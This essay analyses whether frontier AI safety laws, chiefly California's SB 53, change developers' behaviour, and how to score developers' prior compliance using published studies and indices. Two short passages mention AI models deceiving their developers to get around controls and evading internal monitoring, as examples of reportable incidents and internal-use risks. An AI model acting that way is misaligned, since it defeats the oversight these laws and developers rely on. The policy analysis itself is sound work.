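# Do AI safety requirements bind? Measuring prior compliance and spending at frontier developers

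## What it means for a safety requirement to bind

Frontier developers are the companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For years, little besides their own promises governed how they tested those models for dangerous capabilities and what they disclosed about the results. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety duties for them, and members of the US Congress have introduced a federal bill. A safety requirement *binds* a developer if the developer acts differently than it would have without the requirement. This is the economist's sense of the word, which depends on a requirement's effect on behavior rather than its legal force, so a voluntary pledge can bind a developer even when a statute does not.

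California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) illustrates the distinction. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models, and to publish a report with each new model. Most of them already did something like this. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Anthropic (2025), which endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, wrote that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many others already followed. Brookings' explainer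 *What is California’s AI safety law?* considered this an advantage because a common rule makes competition fairer.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that a developer could publish a framework committing it to almost nothing, and could drop any commitment by posting a new version. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* added that the statute does not define an adequate risk assessment or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails one. Newsom conceded that the bill "does a little, not enough."

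The law's effect is fairly easy to identify for one company. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, singled out xAI, which had been criticized for opaque testing and a lack of public reporting, as a developer that the law would compel to disclose more. For companies that had published frameworks on their websites before the law existed, its effect depends on what they would have done next without it.

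### A developer's choice, with and without a minimum

Suppose a developer decides how many weeks to spend testing a new model before release. Testing benefits the company by reducing embarrassing failures and exposure to lawsuits, and by helping customers trust the product. It also takes staff time and computing power, and it delays the release. After some point, another week of testing costs the company more than it is worth. As an example with invented numbers, let the net value to the developer of *s* weeks of testing be V(*s*) = 12*s* − *s*², in millions of dollars. V peaks at $36 million when *s* is six, so a developer under no safety requirement tests for six weeks.

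If a law now sets a minimum of four weeks, the developer still tests for six. The rule does not bind, because the developer has two weeks of *slack*, the amount by which its practice exceeds the required minimum. If the minimum is nine weeks instead, the developer tests for exactly nine, because that is the permitted choice closest to the one it prefers. The rule binds, and it costs the developer $9 million per model, lowering its net value to $27 million.

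Economists measure how much a rule constrains a developer by its *shadow price*, the amount the developer would pay to have the rule relaxed slightly. Under the nine-week minimum, shortening the requirement by one day is worth about $0.84 million to this developer, a rate of roughly $6 million a week (the negative of V's slope at nine weeks). Under the four-week minimum, the shadow price is zero, because a company that tests for six weeks gains nothing from permission to stop after three. In general, the shadow price is zero whenever a developer has slack.

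The shadow price of an AI safety rule can't be observed in a market, but lobbying gives a rough indication of it. Tran reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53 and that Anthropic was the only major developer openly in favour, although Brookings described OpenAI and Google as not having opposed the law. It would be odd for a company to spend money fighting a rule that demands only what it already does if the rule cost it nothing. But the lobbyists' stated complaint was duplicate reporting, which adds paperwork rather than safety work, and a company may also fight a mild law because it fears what the next one will require. Endorsements are no easier to interpret. OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois law, SB 315, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but a company might endorse a rule either because it costs little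 to follow or because it costs rivals more.

The developer's preferred level also changes, so a requirement can start to bind without any change to the law. Suppose that a year later rivals are releasing models faster, delay has become more expensive, and net value is now 8*s* − *s*². The developer would now prefer to test for four weeks. A five-week minimum, which had no effect when the company was testing for six weeks, now adds a week of testing and has a shadow price of $2 million a week.

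### Required, prior, counterfactual and observed practice

Four quantities keep these cases apart:

- **R** is what the rule requires.
- **P** is the developer's practice before the rule, at a stated date.
- **N** is what the developer would be doing at some later date if the rule did not exist. This is the counterfactual.
- **O** is what the developer is observed to do at that later date, with the rule in place.

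In the last example, R is five weeks, P is six, N is four and O is five. Slack at the outset was P − R, or one week. The rule's *additional effect* is O − N, also one week. Someone who compares before with after will compute O − P, get minus one week, and conclude that the law was useless or even harmful. The same comparison can also overstate the law's effect. If a developer tested for two weeks before a five-week rule, and its corporate customers would have pushed it to five weeks anyway, the comparison gives an effect of three weeks when the true effect is zero.

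P is easy to see, at least on paper, because companies publish dated frameworks and model reports on their websites. Whether a company does what its framework describes is harder to establish, and Brookings was careful to write that the law codifies practices that companies "already claim to follow". The additional effect of the rule is O − N, but nobody can observe N for a developer under the rule. P does not appear in that formula, but it is useful as a clue to N. It is a good clue over a few months in which little else changes, and a poor one over several years of rising competition.

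Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 makes claims about both P and N. The claim about P is that developers already followed the practices. The claim about N is that without the law they "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes, and this is the claim that would make the law worth passing. In a later post on its compliance with the statute, Anthropic wrote that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This would be a lock-in effect, where a rule stops developers from giving up what they already do. The prediction comes from an interested party, and Anthropic offered no measurement to support it. But it is plausible, and it shows how a law can have a large effect on companies that already fully complied on the day it passed.

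Companies can start complying with a bill before it becomes law, which makes the choice of baseline date important. Legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, almost a year before it took effect. A baseline taken at the end of that year would count as voluntary anything that developers did because they expected the law. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315 in 2026, according to Mondaq, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework written to match the California, New York and Illinois requirements, though Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. Taking the baseline before a bill is introduced avoids most of this problem.

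The other complication is that N has to include every other law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the New York statute and SB 53 require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A company that complies in California can therefore satisfy New York on these points with the same documents, so New York's law has close to zero additional effect on them while California's stands. If New York had acted first, the same would be true of California's law. An analyst who measures each law against a world that contains the other will find almost no effect from either, even if the two together changed a great deal. It makes more sense to measure the state laws together where their duties coincide, and separately only where they differ.

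### Coverage, current practice, future practice and enforcement

People who argue over whether a law "does anything" often conflate four questions: whether the law applies to a given developer, whether it demands more than the developer does now, whether it will demand more than the developer would do later without it, and whether anyone enforces it.

Sources disagree even about which developers SB 53 covers. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (computer arithmetic operations, a measure of training compute). Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings wrote that no current model reached the compute threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules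 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported that the research organisation Epoch AI was tracking three models above the threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If those estimates are roughly right, Brookings' statement is wrong. CSIS inferred that in practice the law covered only xAI and OpenAI. That seems too narrow, because Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 before the law took effect, even though it has no model on the list.

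Comparing the rule (R) with current practice (P) gives different results for different developers. *Introducing SB53.info*, a LessWrong forum post about an earlier draft of the bill, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had policies that met many of the framework requirements, while xAI had a draft that met a few. A claim that SB 53 binds therefore has to specify which duty and which developer it refers to.

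The comparison with future practice uses N instead of P, and a developer with slack today can have a shortfall in two years. A developer that expects nobody to notice a breach may let O fall below R, and then even a demanding rule leaves practice unchanged. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York is setting up more enforcement capacity. Its law creates a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. How large a penalty must be to deter a developer is a separate question.

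Separating these questions resolves much of the disagreement over SB 53. Anthropic was talking about P and N, while its critics were talking about a low R and weak enforcement, so all of them could be right. They do disagree about how much the law can lock in. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. This prevents it from quietly abandoning its commitments, as Anthropic said, but still allows it to drop them openly. How much the law protects therefore depends on how much a developer fears having to explain itself in public, which will vary with the company and with how closely people are paying attention.

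### Thresholds, floors, caps and procedures

The size tests just described are coverage thresholds, which determine who has duties but impose none themselves. They can still change behaviour. Brookings reports that critics worry companies will keep training runs just below 10²⁶ FLOP, or structure their business to stay under $500 million in revenue.

A floor is a required minimum. For example, a law could require developers to reserve some share of their compute for safety work, though SB 53 does not. Floors on frequency are more common. SB 53 requires a review of the framework at least once a year, and Illinois will require an independent audit every year. For audits, R plainly exceeded P, because *Introducing SB53.info* reported that no major AI developer was publicly known to have undergone a safety audit.

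For a cap, or permitted maximum, slack is instead R − P, and the rule binds when N is higher than R. A limit on the compute used in one training run would be a cap, and a reporting deadline is a cap on delay. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A developer that usually reports after five days has ten days of slack in California but misses New York's deadline by two days.

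Procedural duties make up most of SB 53, and the quantities are hardest to apply to them. The statute lists the subjects that a framework has to address and then requires the developer to comply with whatever it wrote, so the developer in effect sets a large part of its own R. A prudent legal department will set R somewhat below actual practice, so that an ordinary lapse does not become a violation. Anthropic, reasonably, keeps two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53 and other regulation, and its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go beyond the law or differ from it. The compliance framework is therefore the better starting point for finding out what the state can hold Anthropic to, while the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is evidence about P.

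Legislators had tried to write more of the content themselves. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits, a full shutdown capability and safety protocols before training began. SB 53 passed without any of these requirements.

### The main rules and their dates

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

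| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same framework and model reports; incidents within 72 hours; registration with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
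| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar framework, model reports and incident reports, plus a yearly independent audit | Disclosure statements and a ban on false statements from 1 January 2027; most other duties, audits included, from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, top tier for general-purpose models | Models of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and others that the European AI Office designates | Model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reporting; cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025; the detailed Code of Practice is voluntary |
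| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies that signed | Internal controls; an external auditor; a board committee | Voluntary; dates from 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of frontier models, in tiers by size | Frameworks, model reports, independent audits, incident reports | In a House committee, under revision |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, which brought in California's thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Comparisons from before the amendment, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, describe a stricter statute that banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In Illinois, the audits and most other duties start in January 2028, according to the schedule in National Law Review's *Illinois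 Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* also dates the framework and audit duties to 2028, so The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* appears to be mistaken in having the whole Illinois law start in January 2027.

Unlike the others, the Accord is not backed by a statute. The Associated Press described it in September 2026 as an agreement among top technology firms to police themselves. It could still bind in the sense used here if a signatory hired an outside auditor and would not have done so without the Accord.

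Federal law is the part most likely to change. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would have required audits of the largest developers every six months and barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. The two representatives then split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

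The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so it could raise R but not lower it. A federal law that overrode every state rule could reduce what a developer has to do. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

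### Why it matters whether a rule binds

A legislator needs the answer to choose R. If developers would keep their slack for years, the legislature can raise the requirement somewhat at little cost to them. If the shadow price is already high, each further increase will be expensive and developers will fight it. The laws that pass are also a selected sample. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. For example, drafters added third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York's legislators dropped it from the RAISE Act amid fierce opposition, though Illinois kept it. A process that removes whatever developers do not already do will tend to produce statutes with R close to P, so we should expect high prior compliance with the laws that pass.

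A safety requirement's effect on a developer's rivals can matter more to the developer than its direct effect. A company that already tests for six weeks bears almost none of the cost of a five-week minimum, and it benefits if a competitor that would have tested for two weeks now has to test for five.

Critics need to know whether a safety requirement binds because two common objections conflict. If a law is toothless because developers would have done everything it requires anyway, it cannot also be a heavy burden on their work. The main exception is that a duty can cost a company a lot in documentation and legal review without changing its safety practice. Critics who make both objections about the same duty and the same developer should say that they mean this.

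A rule that does not bind today may still be worth having, because developers' preferences change, as in the five-week minimum example, and new developers arrive. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and some of the companies behind them will have no tradition of publishing anything. A law also creates government systems that voluntary practice does not. *Introducing SB53.info* observed that before SB 53, a developer that discovered its leading model's weights had been stolen could probably do no better than email the Attorney General's office. The state now has a reporting channel, and a legislature that later wants to raise R can build on a working system.

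Laws that only write down current practice also carry risks that have little to do with compliance costs. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and a law that only writes down current practice could do the same. Federal preemption is the greater danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation regarded SB 53 as a good first step for California, whose legislature can amend it in any session, but a poor model for Congress, which can take years to revise a statute even when most members agree it needs revising. If Congress adopted a minimum that binds nobody and barred the states from going further, no state could require more until Congress changed the law.

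## Scoring what developers already did before a rule

To measure how much slack a developer had, an analyst scores its practice before the rule (P) against what the rule requires (R). The analyst first splits the rule into single duties, then chooses a baseline date from before the bill was introduced. Next, the analyst collects each developer's documents as they stood on that date and scores every duty against them. A second person then scores the same documents without seeing the first scores, and the analyst reports both the average and the spread between developers. Several of these choices can move a score by 20 percentage points or more, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which choices were made.

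### Splitting the rule and dating the baseline

To score compliance with SB 53, a scorer needs a row for each thing a company could do or fail to do. The text that AGORA reproduces contains 33 of these, leaving aside the whistleblower protections. Thirteen come from the framework clause, which requires a developer to write and publish a framework, implement it, comply with it, and describe in it the developer's approach to ten subjects, ranging from risk thresholds to the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Two more require the developer to review the framework yearly and publish changes within 30 days. Eleven are items in the report on each new model. Of the rest, three concern reports to public authorities, two forbid false statements, and two govern redactions.

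A single percentage for all 33 requirements would mislead. Five of the eleven model-report items are details such as the release date and the languages the model supports, which a company would normally put on a product page. A developer that already did everything except report to the authorities would score 30 out of 33, or 91%, and someone quoting that figure would conclude that the law added almost nothing. But the three requirements it did not already meet are the ones that give the state information the company has not published.

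AGORA dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025, so 31 December 2024 is a sensible baseline. A later date would be a mistake because companies read drafts, and an earlier draft already contained framework duties, even though an analysis by the California Legislature attributes the framework and model-report duties to Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025. The end of 2024 may even be too late. The legislature sent SB 1047 to Governor Newsom that year, and some developers may have written policies in response. Scoring developers at a second, earlier date as well would show whether this changes the results.

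The number of published safety policies depends heavily on the date of the count. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, covered three policies in its first edition in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. SB 53 does not explain all of that growth, because sixteen companies had promised such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. But the December 2025 figure would overstate P by any growth the bill did cause.

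### A ladder of evidence

Two people can read the same documents and reach very different scores because they require different levels of proof. There are four levels, from weakest to strongest: a company's promise to do something; its claim to be doing it, with too little detail to check; its record of what it did, when, and to which model; and confirmation by someone independent of the company.

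The Seoul pledge shows how much a stricter standard of proof can lower a score. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other signatories, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

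| Evidence demanded | Signatories that pass, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Promised: signed the pledge | 20 |
| Claimed as done: published some account of its own safety practices | At least 14 |
| Documented in detail: published a framework for severe risks | 12 |
| Confirmed by an outsider: an auditor checked that the company follows its framework | None publicly known among major developers |

The bottom row relies on *Introducing SB53.info*. Depending on the proof demanded, then, the same pledge yields a score of 100%, 60% or zero.

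The proof a scorer needs depends on the duty. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework, so 12 out of 20 is a solid figure for publication. It is weak evidence that the twelve companies follow their frameworks, which outsiders can't check without access to staff and records. SB 53 covers publishing a framework and complying with it in one sentence, but a scorer has to assess them separately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits, which a scorer should treat as promises until an auditor reports.

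### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The most detailed scoring exercise of this kind is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored sixteen companies on eight commitments. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments covered red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find dangerous behaviour), sharing information with governments and other companies, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change.

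The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the pledges' own words, which gave 480 company-indicator pairs. They gathered blog posts, model documentation and policies, then used an AI search tool to find what they had missed. Companies often withdraw old documents or make them hard to find on their websites, so anyone planning such a study should save copies at the baseline date. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed rather than merely claimed that it had done what it pledged. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

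The average company scored 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Protection of model weights was the weakest commitment, with an average score of 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The two figures differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies scoring zero, while the score tables give it the full three points. Those points change the overall average by only 0.6 percentage points, so an error that barely affects the total can badly distort the score for one duty.

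The two scorers, working independently, agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement could be luck, because the questions were yes-or-no. If each scorer awarded points at about the rate in the final results, they would have agreed on half the pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.51, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. The whole team discussed and settled the 117 disputed pairs, and attributed many of the disputes to the pledges' vague wording. A single scorer could not have revealed these disagreements. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six AI governance arrangements alone, acknowledged that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases, and flagged those cases in an appendix. That is a sensible substitute when no second scorer is available.

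#### What the average hides

A legislator's baseline for a frontier law should include only developers that the law would cover, but the overall average includes others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies such as Adobe and Salesforce lower the overall average, though they are unlikely to train models above SB 53's compute threshold.

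Companies more willing to sign also seem to have scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' practices already fitted the pledges better. If that is right, a high score partly reflects who volunteered and is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything.

Marking AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92.2%, but the pledge concerned audio and images, and eight of the companies received full marks automatically because they did not develop models that produce either. Removing those 32 points, and the 32 company-indicator pairs they came from, lowers the overall average from 53.3% to 50%. A score should be left blank when the duty does not apply to the company. Weighting also affects the average, which is 49% if each of the eight commitments counts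 equally, instead of each indicator.

#### Silence and vague wording

A score of zero in this study means that the search found no adequate document. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a company may have kept a pledge without publishing anything about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish. A company that published nothing broke that commitment, so its average score of 64% is close to a true compliance rate. A lack of published evidence proves little about the protection of model weights, since a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves.

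A range handles missing evidence better than a single score. If the evidence shows that a developer complies with a share *a* of its duties and breaches a share *b*, its true compliance lies between *a* and 1 − *b*. Suppose a developer with ten duties documents compliance with four, clearly breaks one and says nothing about the other five. It scores 40% if silence counts as failure and 90% if it counts as compliance. For the protection of model weights, the range across the sixteen companies is 23% to 100%. The upper end is 100% because the study recorded no proven breaches. We know almost nothing about how well the companies protected their weights, so the headline figure of 17% is misleadingly precise.

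Even the lower end of the range assumes that the documents are truthful. The study used only the companies' own disclosures, excluding leaks and press reports. This treats companies alike, since each controls what it publishes, but it cannot reveal when a company describes a practice it doesn't follow.

Companies usually score higher when a duty is vague. On red-teaming, seven of the sixteen companies (44%) earned the point for testing their own models and eight (50%) for using outside testers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5%) earned the point for testing against every risk that the pledge listed. The same companies, judged on the same documents, would therefore score much higher on a duty to do "some red-teaming" than on a duty to cover the listed risks. Where a pledge was vague, the researchers generally credited any constructive step. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting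 children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

But a strict scorer can also make a vague duty look demanding. The pledge to "empower" trust and safety teams has no obvious test. Wang and colleagues required evidence that such a team existed and had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. When the wording is this vague, the score depends heavily on the scorer, so scorers need to publish their criteria with the score.

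### SB 53, clause by clause

These scores measure what companies did after the 2023 pledges. They can also serve as a baseline of practice before SB 53, because evidence collection ended a week before the bill was introduced. The table covers the six Frontier Model Forum members and matches several of the law's duties to the nearest indicator.

| Duty under SB 53 | Nearest White House indicator | Companies passing, of six |
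|---|---|---|
| State restrictions on a model's use | Reports inappropriate uses | 6 |
| State a model's intended uses | Reports appropriate uses | 5 |
| Summarise the results of risk assessments | Reports safety evaluations | 5 |
| State how far outside evaluators took part | Uses external red-teaming | 4 |
| Report incidents and internal-use risks to the state | Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

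The matches are approximate. For example, a safety evaluation need not concern catastrophic risk, and a company can use outside testers without explaining how much they did. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so the table has no data on the developer that Tran expected SB 53 to affect most. Even so, existing practice clearly covered some of the law's duties better than others. The five rows average 73%, but four of the six companies scored zero in the last row.

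#### Frameworks and model reports

Several leading developers were already publishing frameworks by the baseline date, and METR traces the first such policy to September 2023. SB 53's model-report duties also closely follow existing practice. A developer can meet them by including the required information in a system card or model card, which many companies already released with new models. The drafters who added this provision probably did not expect companies to start from scratch.

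OpenAI had the highest total in the White House study but still failed the indicator on appropriate uses, and Microsoft failed the one on safety evaluations. If the scores are right, SB 53 required each of them to publish something new, though for OpenAI this might be only a paragraph. This is a reason to record how large a gap is as well as whether it exists, since a missing paragraph and a missing testing programme both score zero even though the programme would cost far more to supply.

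#### Reporting incidents to the state

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The law created the channel for these reports, so no developer could have used it earlier, and every developer would score zero if the requirement were read literally. A more informative score would count equivalent practices, such as already telling some government body about serious incidents by a fixed deadline.

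In the White House study, OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, access to their models to assess the risks. Access for testing is at most a partial equivalent of a duty to report incidents. A scorer should also read the incident-response parts of each company's policies and any reporting terms in its agreements with governments. If the scorer finds nothing, the entry should be "not found", with a note of where they looked.

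The definition of an incident makes a track record hard to find. It covers four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

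The theft of a model's weights is not reportable on its own if nobody is hurt. Events serious enough to report should be rare, and a developer that never had one had nothing to report, so a lack of past reports would not show that it was reluctant to report. The scorer can instead check whether the developer had a written procedure that named who would notify which agency, and how quickly.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours. Despite the much shorter deadline, this duty may change developers' behavior less than the 15-day one. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. Most companies would presumably call the police in an emergency anyway, but would be less likely to send a state office a detailed report two weeks later unless required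 to.

Other laws complicate the choice of baseline date. The EU AI Act's incident-reporting duties have applied since August 2025, after SB 53 was introduced but before it took effect. A developer subject to them might therefore have had an equivalent legal duty on 31 December 2025 but not on 31 December 2024. Using the later date would make California's duty look redundant, at least for incidents that both laws cover.

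#### Summaries of internal-use risks

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. For instance, an unreleased model that a company uses to write code might get around the systems meant to monitor it. Developers must send a summary every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

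The score for these summaries depends on whether, at the baseline date, the developer assessed internal use at all and whether it regularly gave the results to a government. A safety framework that mentions internal use is evidence of the assessment only. In its 2026 review, the Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework and urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks before broad internal use rather than afterwards. The review came too late to establish prior practice, but it suggests that leading developers still handled internal use differently from one another months after SB 53 took effect.

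California exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year, but the statute requires no such account of the internal-use summaries. Companies kept this information private before the law, and outside researchers will still be unable to score individual developers on these duties.

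It is therefore fair to say that the framework and model-report clauses codify existing practice for several large developers. The evidence so far does not support saying the same about reports to the state. The legislature's finding about voluntary frameworks does not cover incident reporting, and Brookings said only that "much of the law" codifies existing practice.

### Comparing published policies with California and EU requirements

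In its comparison, METR recorded which of the twelve policies included each of nine common elements. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would require stronger protection. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and nine specified when or how often to run evaluations. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven addressed how to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

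That comes to 89 of a possible 108, or 82%, far above the White House average. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. METR recorded what the policies contain and did not test whether companies followed them. It also selected elements that the policies had in common, which made high scores likely, and left out companies with no policy. If the eight Seoul signatories without a severe-risk framework counted as zero on every element, the score would fall to 49%.

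The policies of the developers most likely to face frontier laws look more complete. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all had capability thresholds, weight security and deployment safeguards, which correspond to three of the ten subjects that an SB 53 framework must address. SB 53 also covers critical incidents and internal use, but none of METR's nine headings deals specifically with either, so a comparison based on what companies already wrote about can easily miss what a new law adds.

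METR also compared the company policies with passages from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, and its provisions on thresholds are more demanding than those in California's SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define and assess any thresholds they use. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, signatories are expected to define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable, be based on model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached.

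A policy can satisfy California's version and still fall short of the EU's. Microsoft, for example, describes the capability thresholds in its framework as qualitative and defends this as a source of flexibility. It is debatable whether qualitative thresholds can be "measurable" in the Code's sense. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. If the institute is right that these thresholds aren't measurable enough, the same documents show prior compliance with California's duty but fall short of the Code's.

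xAI illustrates the gap between a document and a practice. METR counted its policy as having both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. The policy itself describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute later found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, and considered the thresholds effectively non-binding. METR was right that the text was there, but it would be a mistake to count that text as evidence that xAI would hold back a dangerous model.

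### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest of these comparisons. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks and journalism, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, using absolute standards rather than ranking the companies. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is zero.

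| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
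| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The average of the nine overall scores is about 1.27, and only Meta scores close to it. Three companies score above 2 and five score below 0.9. The leaders would already exceed a rule set near the average, while the companies at the bottom would have to make large changes if it covered them. Existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems) was the weakest domain. Six companies failed it, and the highest grade was a D+.

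These grades are not compliance scores, because some indicators have nothing to do with any legal duty, including whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed, though they can for the White House study. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

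The grades can also mix voluntary practice with the effects of law. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework, yet each received a D- in that domain, only one step below xAI, which had published one. The institute attributed these two grades largely to China's regulatory environment. Counting regulation may be a reasonable way to judge how safe a company is, but an analyst measuring voluntary practice would have to remove its effect from the grades.

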